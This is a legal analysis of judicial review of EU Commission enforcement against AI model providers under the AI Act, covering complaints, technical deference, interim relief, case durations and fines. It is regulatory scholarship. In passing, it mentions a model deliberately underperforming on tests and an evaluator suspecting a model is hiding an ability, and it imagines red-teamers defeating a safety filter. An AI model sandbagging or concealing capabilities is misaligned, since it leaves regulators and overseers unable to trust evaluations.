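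Third parties' two-month time limit runs from publication or, if the decision is not published, from the day they learn of it. Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so a customer may first hear of one when a function stops working. It should then ask for the full text promptly, because the courts do not let applicants postpone the deadline by waiting to ask.

### When a complaint goes unanswered

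Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain to the AI Office that a model provider has broken the Act. The Office opened a reporting channel for them, separate from the tools for whistleblowers and other complaints (Mätzler). The channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A downstream provider could complain about missing documentation or poor cybersecurity, for example.

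If the Commission does not respond, the company can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. It must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the company has another two months, plus 10 days for distance, to go to court. A call to act on 1 June 2027 would allow an action from 1 August until 11 October.

The action has limited value, because the Commission can end the failure to act by replying, even with a refusal. It is also unclear whether the company has a right to a formal decision that it could challenge. In competition law, the Commission must examine a complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, although it may set priorities and need not investigate every case. The AI Act gives a right to complain but does not specify how the Commission must respond. A court could read similar duties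 into the general right to good administration, but would be unlikely to order the Commission to restrict a model or impose a fine.

### Warnings and informal pressure

A public warning can damage a developer within hours, but the developer normally cannot have it annulled because it has no binding legal effects. In September 2026 the Commission's spokesman spoke of recalling models when asked about OpenAI's agents. According to Cornelißen, he also said that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers or investors might have reacted, but neither company could have had the remarks annulled, because the remarks did not oblige it to do anything.

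A Commission spokesman's statement can occasionally count as a decision that can be challenged in court. In 1994 the General Court allowed Air France to challenge an oral statement that British Airways' purchase of the airline Dan-Air fell outside EU merger control. The statement settled a legal question because it meant the Commission would not review the deal. If a spokesman announced that a named model must leave the EU market by a set date, its developer could argue that this was also a decision.

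Pressure that the Commission applies through a third party usually cannot be challenged in court either. In *Case T-113/89* (1990), Dutch pharmaceutical associations challenged a letter in which a European commissioner gave the Dutch government an opinion on an agreement in their industry. The Court of First Instance found that the letter had no binding effects. It reached the same result in *Vereniging Prodifarma e.a. v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), although the government had taken the opinion into account in its own measures.

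The largest gap concerns changes that a developer makes "voluntarily". If the AI Office suggests in a meeting that a launch would be unwise, and the developer postpones it, the courts have no Commission act to annul. IBM's case ended similarly. After losing in 1981, IBM gave the Commission undertakings in 1984, including one to disclose interface information earlier. The Commission then suspended its case and never adopted a final decision, so no court ruled on IBM's complaints about the statement of objections. A developer that wants judicial review must therefore insist on a formal request, which brings publicity and the risk of a fine.

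### Damages

Article 340 TFEU makes the EU liable for damage its institutions cause. A developer can claim damages within five years, even if the Commission's conduct was not an act it could challenge. Under *Bergaderm* (2000), the developer must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. Where the Commission has discretion, a breach is sufficiently serious only if the Commission manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion.

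These conditions make claims over public warnings difficult. A false statement about a model or a leak of confidential test results might meet them, but an accurate warning in strong language would not. In *Malagutti-Vezinhet* (2004), the General Court dismissed a French exporter's claim for compensation after an EU food alert about pesticide residues in apples.

Causation is an even greater obstacle for a developer that gave in to pressure. After UPS won the annulment of the decision blocking its purchase of TNT, it claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. In 2022 the General Court accepted that withholding the economic model had been a sufficiently serious breach. But it rejected the claim because UPS had not shown that the Commission would otherwise have approved the deal, and because UPS had abandoned the purchase as soon as the Commission announced its decision. A developer that postponed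 a launch after an informal conversation would find causation even harder to prove than UPS did, because it had not received a decision.

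## How closely do EU judges examine a technical finding?

EU judges decide for themselves what the AI Act means and check whether the Commission has its facts right. On complex technical judgments, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, they do not replace the Commission's view with their own. They annul such a judgment only if it contains a manifest error of assessment, meaning a plain error that makes the conclusion implausible, or if the Commission did not examine the matter properly. A developer will therefore usually lose if it can show only that its own experts disagree, but it has a much better chance if it can point to something important the Commission ignored.

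These rules are settled in fields such as customs, mergers and chemicals. How judges would apply them to AI models is inference.

### Where the Commission's room for judgment begins

If the Commission claimed that the duty to "mitigate" systemic risks in Article 55 means removing them completely, the General Court could hold that the Commission had misread the law, without asking whether its reading was reasonable. The court can also check ordinary facts, such as the date of a test or the version of a model. The Commission has more discretion when it has to draw conclusions from facts that only specialists can interpret.

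Krajewski explains in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* that judges may not say what the best technical answer would have been, but must check that the authority reasoned rationally and took care. He cites one of the pesticide judgments, under which a company proves a manifest error if its evidence makes the authority's factual assessments "implausible". Showing that another assessment was also plausible is not enough.

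The judges also depend heavily on what the developer's lawyers argue. They can raise a few points themselves, such as the Commission's lack of competence, but they cannot raise a manifest error that the developer missed.

### A microscope and the duty of care

The leading case on careful examination is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). A Munich university imported a Japanese electron microscope, and the German customs office demanded DM 31,110 in duty. Scientific instruments were exempt unless a European company made one of equivalent scientific value. The Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent, so the university had to pay.

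The German court that referred the case doubted whether it was still right to review such decisions only for manifest error or misuse of power. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed room for technical judgment. But it held that procedural guarantees matter even more when an authority has such room, because otherwise judges cannot check whether it had a proper basis for its decision. The Commission had broken three of these guarantees:

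- It had to examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially. It always followed its group of experts, but nothing showed that they knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or had consulted anyone who did.
- It had to let the university put its case. The university knew best what its research required, but it had no opportunity to comment.
- It had to give adequate reasons. It had copied the wording of an earlier decision.

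The Court declared the decision invalid without deciding which microscope was better.

A developer could use the first point against a Commission decision based on a model evaluation. Suppose cybersecurity specialists test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and no biologist checks its answers. The developer could challenge the finding even if the answers were dangerous, because the Commission would have relied on people who could not judge them. The AI Office has a small evaluation unit, so it may often need outside experts to avoid this problem.

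### What the evidence must show

*Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P) concerned a Commission prediction about a merger. Tetra Laval, the world leader in carton packaging, wanted to buy Sidel, the leading French maker of equipment for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal in 2001 because it expected customers to move from cartons to plastic and Tetra to use its power over them to sell Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the veto, partly because the evidence for this prediction was weak. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had demanded too much proof and left it too little discretion. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 15 February 2005, as Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005) reported.

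The Court held that judges must review how the Commission interprets economic information. It set out five requirements for the evidence, which other EU judgments have since applied to scientific questions too. A model evaluation could fail any of them:

| The evidence must | How an evaluation could fail |
|---|---|
| Be factually accurate | The decision attributes an old version's answers to the current model |
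| Be reliable | Two graders often disagree about whether the same answer is dangerous |
| Be consistent | Two test runs give opposite results, and the decision mentions only one |
| Contain all the information needed to assess the situation | Nobody checked whether an ordinary web search gives the same help |
| Be capable of supporting the conclusion | The test measured textbook knowledge, but the Commission concludes that the model can guide laboratory work |

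The Court was particularly strict about evidence because the Commission was predicting how Tetra would behave years later, through a chain of causes and effects that was hard to establish. The Court also held that the Commission should have considered Tetra's promises not to exploit its position, which it had refused to do. By analogy, if a developer offers to monitor accounts and block suspicious customers, the Commission should consider whether this would work before it predicts that criminals will misuse the model.

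### When the Commission departs from its experts

The Commission does not have to adopt the conclusions of the scientific panel or of the experts it appoints. The classic case on departing from scientific advice is *Pfizer* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance decided in 2002. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it might help bacteria become resistant to medicines. Its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

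The court upheld the ban. It held that the institutions needed a proper scientific assessment by independent and highly qualified experts, but could reach a different conclusion from the committee if they explained why. Their reasons had to be at least at the same scientific level as the committee's opinion. The institutions met this standard by using parts of the committee's analysis and other scientific reports.

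If outside evaluators called a model's risk moderate and the Commission still wanted to withdraw the model, the Commission would need a technical answer to the evaluators' reasoning, perhaps based on other tests. It could not just reply that it took a more cautious view.

The Commission also cannot treat an expert opinion as more certain than it is. Krajewski describes a case about chromium trioxide, a hazardous chemical that the Commission had authorised for certain uses because it thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The European Parliament challenged the authorisation and won, because the Commission's scientific advisers had found so many gaps in the applicant's data that the Commission could not properly conclude that the legal condition was met. The judges could rely on the experts' own reservations without choosing between rival scientific theories. The Commission could face the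 same difficulty if evaluators write that their results are "preliminary" or cover only a few attempts.

### How sure must the Commission be?

The standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be before treating something as established. *CK Telecoms* (C-376/20 P) arose from the Commission's decision in May 2016 to block the British mobile operator Three from buying its rival O2. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020, partly because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition.

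The Court of Justice disagreed in July 2023, setting aside the General Court's judgment and sending the case back, according to its press release *The General Court must rule once more* (2023). Noerr's *European Court of Justice backs up European Commission's tough approach* explains that the Commission needed only sufficiently cogent evidence that the harm was "more likely than not". Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) points out that the ruling did not depart from the principles of *Tetra Laval*. The Commission therefore has to show a lower probability than the General Court had demanded, but its evidence still has to pass the same checks.

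The standard does not apply straightforwardly to AI models. In a merger case, the Commission must either allow or forbid the deal, and the Court considered that the law favours neither result. Under the AI Act, the Commission can instead leave a model alone, ask more questions or request a mild measure. Article 93(1)(b) also has its own wording, "serious and substantiated concern".

A fine probably requires firmer proof than a request for safeguards. In competition cases, companies facing a fine are presumed innocent, so any real doubt about whether they broke the rules counts in their favour. A developer accused of breaching Article 55 could probably rely on the same principle. Evidence from one evaluation might therefore justify a request for safeguards but not a fine.

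### Titanium dioxide

The most useful recent precedent concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment found in paint, medicines, food and toys. In 2016 a French health agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) of the European Chemicals Agency recommended the milder category of "suspected" carcinogen, for certain powders made up of at least 1% very small particles. The Commission adopted that classification in 2019.

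Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued the Commission in the EU General Court (*CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, 2022). Five member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Chemicals Agency intervened on the Commission's side, but the Commission lost because of how the RAC had handled one study.

In that study, named after its lead author, Heinrich, rats developed lung tumours after breathing titanium dioxide. Lungs can clear away some dust, but they become overloaded if an animal inhales too much. Tumours in badly overloaded lungs may not show that the substance itself is dangerous. The study would not be reliable enough if the overload had been excessive, so the RAC had to check that it had not been.

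The check depended on the volume the particles filled in the lungs, which is their mass divided by their density. The RAC used the standard density of single particles. But very small titanium dioxide particles stick together in clumps with gaps between the particles, so the clumps are less dense and the same mass takes up more space. By using the higher density, the RAC may have underestimated the overload and so overestimated the study's reliability.

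The General Court found a manifest error in November 2022 and annulled the classification. The Commission had relied on the RAC's opinion, so the RAC's error was also the Commission's (ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide* (2025)). The classification rules also required the tumours to come from an "intrinsic property" of the substance, and the court held that they did not. The Court of Justice later treated this second point as additional and did not rule on it.

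France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice that the General Court had taken over the scientists' job, even though "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists" (Kila, *Titanium Dioxide*, 2025). The RAC had known about the clumping and had still chosen the standard density. She thought a poor explanation of that choice did not prove that the RAC had ignored the issue. Judges could still annul a classification if the choice behind it was "scientifically impossible".

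On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment but found that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review by deciding for itself that the density value was wrong, a question that required a scientific assessment. The annulment stood because the RAC had not taken all relevant factors into account, according to the press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). Kila quotes the central point of the reasoning, which is that nothing in the RAC's opinion allowed judges to conclude that it had considered the clumping when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse the RAC from addressing the clumping in its opinion.

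The Court also rejected the argument that one study could not have been decisive because the RAC had weighed all the evidence together. An authority may give some evidence more weight, but if its conclusion depends on that evidence, a serious flaw in it can invalidate the whole decision. If the Commission's finding against an AI provider depended on one seriously flawed test, it could not defend the finding by citing nine other tests.

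The two courts' approaches are hard to tell apart in practice. As ALTIUS notes, judges often have to weigh the same considerations that determine the correct answer just to identify an error. It helped in this case that the RAC itself knew about the clumping, so the judges did not have to discover a scientific problem the experts had missed. If the RAC had explained in a few convincing paragraphs why the standard density was still appropriate, the classification might well have survived.

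### Meta, Apple and X

EU judges have mostly decided recent cases brought by large technology companies on law, procedure and the adequacy of the stated reasons, rather than on technical errors. Meta partly won its case in June 2026 because the Commission gave inadequate reasons for classifying Facebook Marketplace as it did. The judges did not hold that Marketplace could never be a gatekeeper service.

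Five weeks later, Apple lost a challenge to its own gatekeeper status, which requires it to open its App Store and iPhone operating system to more competition, according to Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026). Apple had argued that its app stores for different devices were separate services and that requiring it to make iOS work with rivals' products was disproportionate. These were mainly disputes about how to classify a service and what the legislature may demand. South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026) reports that the General Court dismissed the actions on the App Store and iOS and held those on the messaging service iMessage inadmissible. The court therefore did not rule on the substance of the iMessage claims. It probably held them inadmissible because the Commission had decided in 2024 not to designate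 iMessage, which left Apple with little to challenge.

The case of X (formerly Twitter) is closer to a future AI case because it involves a fine. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists among the grounds a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users and a database of advertisements that was not transparent enough. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that three actions against the fine reached the General Court on 16 February 2026: one by Elon Musk, one by X.AI Holdings and one by two other X companies.

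The official notice of *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), an action before the EU General Court, lists eight claims, none of which is mainly about a technical mistake by the Commission. Three concern whether X.AI Holdings can be liable for the platform. In three more, the company argues that the Commission misread the law's rules on deceptive design, advertising databases and researchers' access to data. The other two concern the company's rights of defence, including evidence the Commission allegedly did not disclose, and the fine.

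That choice makes sense because judges review legal interpretation in full. Meta and Apple each waited about two and a half years for their judgments, and at that pace a ruling on X would come in the second half of 2028. The ruling could show how strictly the court reviews the first fine under a new digital law, and how it treats X.AI's complaint that the Commission ignored the novelty of the alleged infringement. The first developer fined under the AI Act would probably make the same complaint.

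### Law, facts and predictions in an inadequacy finding

Suppose a developer relies on a filter to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. A team appointed by the Commission spends two weeks trying to get past the filter and succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. The Commission concludes that the developer has not mitigated the risk, because criminals will defeat the filter within months.

The court would first have to interpret Article 55 and decide for itself whether the duty to mitigate a risk requires a filter that can withstand two weeks of attack by professionals. The Commission's guidance and the Code of Practice might inform the judges but would not bind them. A developer with a convincing legal argument should start with it, because the developer only has to prove that the Commission's view was wrong, not that it was implausible.

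Some of the Act's terms raise both legal and technical questions. The meaning of "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a) is a legal question. The phrase could mean the best method that exists anywhere, or the best that specialists generally use. Whether a particular test for cyberattacks meets that standard is a technical question, on which the Commission would have more discretion.

The result of 12 in 40 is a matter of fact. The developer could dispute it by showing that the team had tested an old version, or that the filter was switched off during five of the successful attempts. Judges can follow such evidence without knowing how a language model works. Obtaining the records is harder, especially if the Commission has prevented the developer from keeping a log.

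*Tetra Laval* shows how a court might break down the prediction about criminals. Criminals would have to find the method the evaluators used, the model's help would have to work against real systems, and the developer would have to fail to notice them in time. If each step had an 80% chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all three would be about 51%. A fourth step as likely as the others would lower it to about 41%. Judges do not calculate in this way, and the Commission does not need exact figures, but its decision would be vulnerable if it proved the first step thoroughly and assumed the others.

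### "Serious and substantiated concern" when the science is unsettled

Judges would probably interpret this phrase from Article 93(1)(b) themselves and then leave the Commission some room in applying it.

A concern can sensibly be called "serious and substantiated" even if the disaster is unlikely. If careful evaluators saw a 5% chance that a model would enable an attack killing thousands of people, the concern would clearly be serious. "Substantiated" suggests that the concern must rest on evidence rather than on general worries about AI. It is less clear how sure the Commission must be that the model has the dangerous ability. A court might require this to be more likely than not, or it might accept a weaker but well-documented suspicion, as the pesticide cases suggest.

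Specialists do not agree on how to measure such abilities. One team may ask a model exam questions, another may have experts try to extract dangerous help, and a third may test whether beginners complete a task better with the model than without it. These methods can produce different results for the same model. The Commission does not commit a manifest error merely by choosing a method that some respected researchers dislike, but it needs to explain its choice and address the method's known weaknesses.

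One such weakness resembles the clumping of titanium dioxide. If a model has seen the test questions during training, it may recall the answers, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new problems. If the evaluators knew that half of their questions had been on the internet for a year but used the full score without comment, the court could, by analogy with the 2025 judgment, annul the finding because the Commission had ignored a relevant factor. The court could not determine the true score itself. The Commission could have avoided annulment on this ground by repeating the test with new questions and recording that the result hardly changed.

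The same reasoning helps the Commission when a developer relies on reassuring results from its own tests. If the developer never checked whether its model was deliberately underperforming, it has also failed to account for a known problem, and the Commission could reasonably give the results less weight.

Judges normally assess a decision by the facts and knowledge available when the authority made it. A study published a year later that discredits the test would not make the original decision unlawful, but the developer could use it to ask the Commission to lift the measure.

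### Deference or stricter review?

The best reason for judges to defer is that they may get the science wrong. Krajewski argues that generalists can check whether an expert's reasoning is consistent but often cannot tell whether it is reliable, since mistaken reasoning can also be consistent. Experts also learn some of what they know through practice and cannot easily put it into words. An experienced evaluator may suspect from a model's odd pattern of answers that it is hiding an ability, but struggle to prove this to a court.

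Krajewski cites concerns that the rules on who may sue leave the EU courts relying mainly on science that the regulated industries produce or supply. Some scholars also fear that stricter review would make it harder for authorities to act on early warnings. A frontier developer has far more researchers and computing power than the AI Office, so it could flood a case with technical objections. If a court wrongly annulled a safeguard against biological weapons, the harm might be irreversible.

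However, the case for deference depends on how reliable the authority is. In the titanium dioxide case, a specialised committee gave an opinion and companies could comment on both the original proposal and the Commission's draft, but the decision still had a serious gap. The AI Act lets the Commission investigate a developer, have its own AI Office test the model, and then decide the case. It does not require an opinion from an independent scientific body before the Commission requests a measure. Some EU agencies, including the Chemicals Agency, have boards of appeal that include both lawyers and technical specialists, but the AI Office has no such board.

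Krajewski also warns against "concealed" deference, in which a court writes many pages about the science but accepts whatever reply the authority gave. A developer's case would then only appear to have been reviewed thoroughly.

The case for strict review is stronger for the Commission's method than for its conclusions. A court can ask who did the test, what they left out and whether the result supports the decision, and the Commission can answer such questions if it has worked carefully. Such review reduces safety only slightly, because a careful authority can still act on uncertain evidence. If judges decided how much risk from a model is acceptable, they would take over a choice that the legislature gave to the Commission. The 2025 judgment makes roughly this distinction, though it is hard to apply in borderline cases.

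### Could the court appoint its own experts?

The General Court's rules of procedure allow it to commission an expert report. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the Court of Justice obtained two reports on whether similar prices proved that producers had colluded, and then annulled most of the Commission's decision. But such reports are rare. According to Krajewski, in practice the EU courts do not appoint independent experts or hear the parties' experts, and judges speak only with lawyers at hearings.

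One objection to appointing an expert is that the judges may still have to settle the technical dispute themselves. If the developer and the Commission both challenge the court's expert, the judges must decide who is right, and they may need another expert to do so. Independent experts are also hard to find, because many people who can evaluate frontier models have worked for a developer, for a company that tests models for developers, or for a public authority.

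Experts would be most useful for narrow factual questions. The court could ask one to repeat the 40 attempts against the filter on the same version of the model, or to check how many answers the evaluators had misgraded. This would work only if someone had kept that version and the full test records, so a developer should preserve both as soon as a dispute begins. An expert could do much less to settle whether criminals will defeat the filter next year, because that also depends on the criminals' skill and persistence and on what the developer does before then.

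Until the court changes its practice, a developer has to put its technical case in writing. The most useful report from its own experts would identify a specific omission in the Commission's evaluation, explain in plain language why it matters, and show how far it could change the result. The developer should send that report to the Commission before the decision so that, if the Commission ignores it, the developer can show the judges which relevant factor the Commission left out.

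## What can the courts do during and after a case?

The EU courts can suspend a Commission decision while a case is pending, but they rarely do, so a developer will usually have to obey a restriction until the judgment. The courts can then annul the restriction but not rewrite it. They have more power over a fine, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. If the Commission loses only on procedure, it may soon issue a corrected version of the same decision.

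### Suspension by the court

Under Article 278 TFEU, an action does not by itself suspend the contested act. EU acts count as lawful until a court finds otherwise, so the President of the General Court, who normally decides on suspension, grants it only exceptionally. The developer must apply in a separate document and meet three conditions:

1. Arguable case: at least one of the developer's arguments must appear, at first sight, not unfounded. A difficult legal question with no obvious answer is enough.
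2. Urgency: the developer must show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
3. Balance of interests: the developer's interest in a suspension must outweigh the interest in applying the decision at once.

The application fails if any one of these is missing. The first should be the easiest for an AI developer to meet, because so many of the Commission's powers over models are open to dispute. For example, a challenge to the Commission's interim measures raises a serious question about their legal basis.

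Few applications succeed. In 2025 the General Court dealt with 39, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). The court dismissed 28 and granted one, in a public procurement dispute. The other ten ended without a ruling on the request.

### Why ByteDance failed

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged its gatekeeper designation on 16 November 2023 and applied for a suspension four days later. Its new obligations were due to apply from 6 March 2024. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024), ByteDance feared the harm from having to disclose how TikTok profiles its users. It also said that needing users' consent to combine TikTok's data with data from its other services would hold back a new business.

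The President refused the suspension on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown urgency, and therefore did not examine the other two conditions. The detailed description of TikTok's profiling would go only to the Commission and the EU's data protection board, and ByteDance could leave its business secrets out of the public summary. ByteDance had no evidence for its assumption that many users would refuse consent, and it gave practically no figures for its losses.

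A developer would therefore need accounts, customer contracts and documented forecasts, not just a claim that it will fall behind in a fast-moving market. It would also struggle to stop the AI Office from examining a model's weights, because officials and outside experts have to keep what they see confidential. The developer would need concrete evidence that the Commission's arrangements made a leak or theft likely.

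Another problem is that the President took 81 days to decide, which would be far too long for a developer whose model the Commission had blocked just before its release. The court's rules allow a provisional suspension before the Commission has replied, so the developer should ask for one at the outset.

### Does a lost market position count as irreparable harm?

Financial harm usually does not count, because the company can claim damages if it wins. The ByteDance order lists exceptions for harm that would threaten the company's survival before the judgment, that would substantially affect its market share given its size and the group it belongs to, or that is impossible to quantify.

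A case brought by Amazon made the exception for market share harder to use. The Commission had designated Amazon's store as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, which required Amazon to publish an archive of its advertisements. In September 2023 the President of the General Court suspended this requirement. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union (C-639/23 P(R)). In March 2024 the Court's Vice-President set the suspension aside because the Commission had not been given a chance to respond to some of Amazon's arguments, and he then decided on Amazon's request himself.

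The Vice-President held that a company must show structural or legal obstacles that would stop it from regaining a significant part of its lost market share after winning its case. Amazon's expert had suggested that sellers might get used to other platforms and stay there, but had not assessed how likely this was.

AI developers would face the same difficulty. If the Commission makes a developer withdraw a model and its business customers move to a rival, the loss looks temporary as long as they can switch back by changing a few lines of code. The developer would have a better argument if those customers had signed long contracts with the rival, or had rebuilt and retested their products at great expense.

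The developer's size also matters. A developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, including €3 billion from the EU, might lose €6 billion over two years without risking collapse. A smaller one with a turnover of €200 million, mostly from European customers, could run out of money before the judgment. Even then, the President would consider whether its parent company or main shareholders could keep it in business.

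The assumption that damages can make up for lost sales is doubtful, because claims against the Commission seldom succeed, as UPS found. But the Vice-President held that uncertainty about winning damages does not in itself make a loss irreparable. A court can therefore reject a developer's application because the developer could claim damages later, even though that claim may then fail.

Amazon did better on business secrets. The Vice-President accepted that the harm from disclosing them was irreparable, because Amazon could never find out who had read the archive or how they had used it, and so could not quantify its loss. A developer could rely on this part of the ruling if the Commission intended to publish confidential test results or show them to a competitor.

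### How a safety risk weighs in the balance

Amazon still lost on the balance of interests. Even without a suspension, it would benefit from an annulment because it could then stop updating the archive. A suspension could delay the aims of the Digital Services Act for years and allow what the judge called "an online environment threatening fundamental rights" to persist (quoted in NDTV's *Amazon Loses Court Fight To Suspend European Union Tech Rules' Ad Clause*).

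Danger to life weighs heavily when a court decides whether to suspend a measure. In 1996 the United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to suspend the ban on exports of British beef during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis. The Court accepted that the ban might do damage that would be hard to repair, but refused because a suspension could cause serious harm to public health that no later judgment could undo. A judge would probably reason the same way about a model that gives usable help with biological weapons. At this stage, the Commission would need more than speculation about the danger, but not conclusive proof.

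The judge would also ask whether the final judgment could still reverse what had happened in the meantime. If the court suspended a ban on publishing a model's weights, the developer could publish them the next day, and a later victory for the Commission could not undo the release. The developer has a better chance of getting a suspension if the model has been in use for a year without known harm and runs only on the developer's own servers, where it could still be switched off if the developer lost.

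A developer should consider asking for less than a full suspension. Article 279 TFEU allows the judge to order any necessary interim measures. When the President of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish its archive, the company still had to compile it. In Meta's dispute over document requests, the President ordered a virtual data room for sensitive papers instead of blocking the requests. An AI developer could offer to keep a restricted model available only to vetted customers, with an extra filter, until the judgment.

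### How long a case takes

The General Court took 16 months on average to close a case in 2025, down from 18.5 months in 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure counts 404 nearly identical pension cases as one, and the average is 18.9 months if they are counted separately.

An AI developer should expect to wait longer, because the average includes many trade mark disputes and cases that the court closed without a full judgment. In competition cases that ended with a judgment, the average was 32.5 months. It was 23.4 months for "other direct actions", again counting the pension cases as one. This category includes cases on digital regulation and would probably include cases under the AI Act.

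The table shows how many new models a developer would release during a case if it released one every four months.

| Type of case | Duration | New models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited case (ByteDance) | 8 months | 2 |
| Judgment in "other direct actions" | 23.4 months | 5 |
| Judgment in a competition case | 32.5 months | 8 |
| Competition judgment plus an average appeal | 47.6 months | 11 |

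The General Court decided ByteDance's case quickly because it agreed to an expedited procedure on 8 December 2023. It held the hearing on 29 April 2024 and gave judgment in July, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). The Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper on the same day as ByteDance, but the court did not rule on Apple's challenge until 8 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

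The court grants this procedure sparingly, accepting three requests and refusing 11 in 2025. The procedure usually allows only one round of written argument, which suits a narrow legal question, such as whether the Commission can use Article 93(1)(a) to enforce Article 55. It would be poorly suited to a dispute over hundreds of model tests.

An appeal can also cancel out the time saved. ByteDance appealed, and the Advocate General did not give his opinion until 15 October 2026, some 27 months after the judgment. Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the opinion covers only part of the appeal.

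### When the Commission can impose a fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, mishandling an information request, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, all four grounds require intent or negligence.

The ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher, affects large and small developers differently:

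| Yearly turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |

The fixed amount is therefore harsher on smaller developers. Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two amounts, but that rule does not apply to fines under Article 101. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined €15 million, although the principle of proportionality should prevent that.

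The text is not entirely clear about which year's turnover counts. In competition law, the "preceding" year is normally the one before the Commission's decision, not the one before the infringement. On that reading, if a developer's turnover grew from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation, its maximum fine would rise from €150 million to €600 million.

It is also unclear whether the turnover of a developer's parent company counts. Competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one "undertaking". Article 99 of the AI Act uses that word, but Article 101 refers only to providers and "their" turnover. A developer owned by a much larger group could argue that the legislature meant the developer's own sales. The Commission would reply that groups could then avoid large fines by placing each model in a small subsidiary.

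### Intent, negligence and the amount

The requirement of intent or negligence gives providers modest protection, at least if the courts follow competition law. In that field, a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if it did not know that it was breaking the law. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that mistaken legal advice does not excuse a company. An AI developer that skipped a test its own staff had called essential could hardly deny negligence.

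A developer could make a better case if the dispute were about what Article 55 means. The article does not specify how much risk may remain. If a developer chose a reasonable threshold, explained it to the AI Office and heard no objection, it could argue that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law. That argument would be weaker once the Commission had published guidance or decided a similar case.

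Article 101 contains no formula for calculating fines. The Commission must consider the seriousness and duration of the infringement and the provider's commitments, but the article does not specify whether commitments lower or raise the fine. A signatory that kept its commitments could reasonably expect a reduction, but the Commission might treat a broken commitment as making the infringement worse.

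Article 99 gives national authorities a much longer list of factors to consider when imposing fines, including cooperation, the number of people affected and steps to reduce the harm. Article 101 does not repeat these factors, but a developer can still raise them, because a fine that ignored prompt repairs or full cooperation might be disproportionate.

Paying a fine is less urgent than obeying a restriction. Under the EU's financial rules, a company that challenges a fine can provide a bank guarantee or pay provisionally until the case ends. If it pays and then wins, the Commission must repay the money with interest.

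### Unlimited jurisdiction and full review

Article 101(5) gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can replace the Commission's amount with their own. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android operating system. The General Court rejected one of the Commission's findings in 2022 and set a new fine of about €4.1 billion. The Court of Justice later dismissed Google's appeal, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*.

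A court can also raise a fine, though this is rare. In 2007 the Court of First Instance increased BASF's fine in a cartel case by only about €54,000, to just over €35 million. The risk is worth considering, but it need not determine whether a developer sues.

The power covers only the amount of the fine, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Galp Energía* (2016). Judges cannot use it to find a different infringement or to write a better safety framework. If the Commission fines a developer for outdated tests and poor security, and the court upholds only the security finding, it can lower the fine, but it cannot justify the full amount by adding an accusation the Commission never made.

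*Chalkor* (C-386/10 P, 2011) is the leading judgment on how thoroughly courts must review a fine. The Commission had fined Chalkor, a Greek maker of copper tubes, for taking part in a cartel. The company argued that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission and so denied it a fair hearing. The Court of Justice held that judges must review both the law and the facts in depth, and may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid doing so. This review, together with the courts' power to change the fine, satisfies the right to an effective remedy. Chalkor still lost, because the General Court had carried out a full review despite its references to the Commission's discretion.

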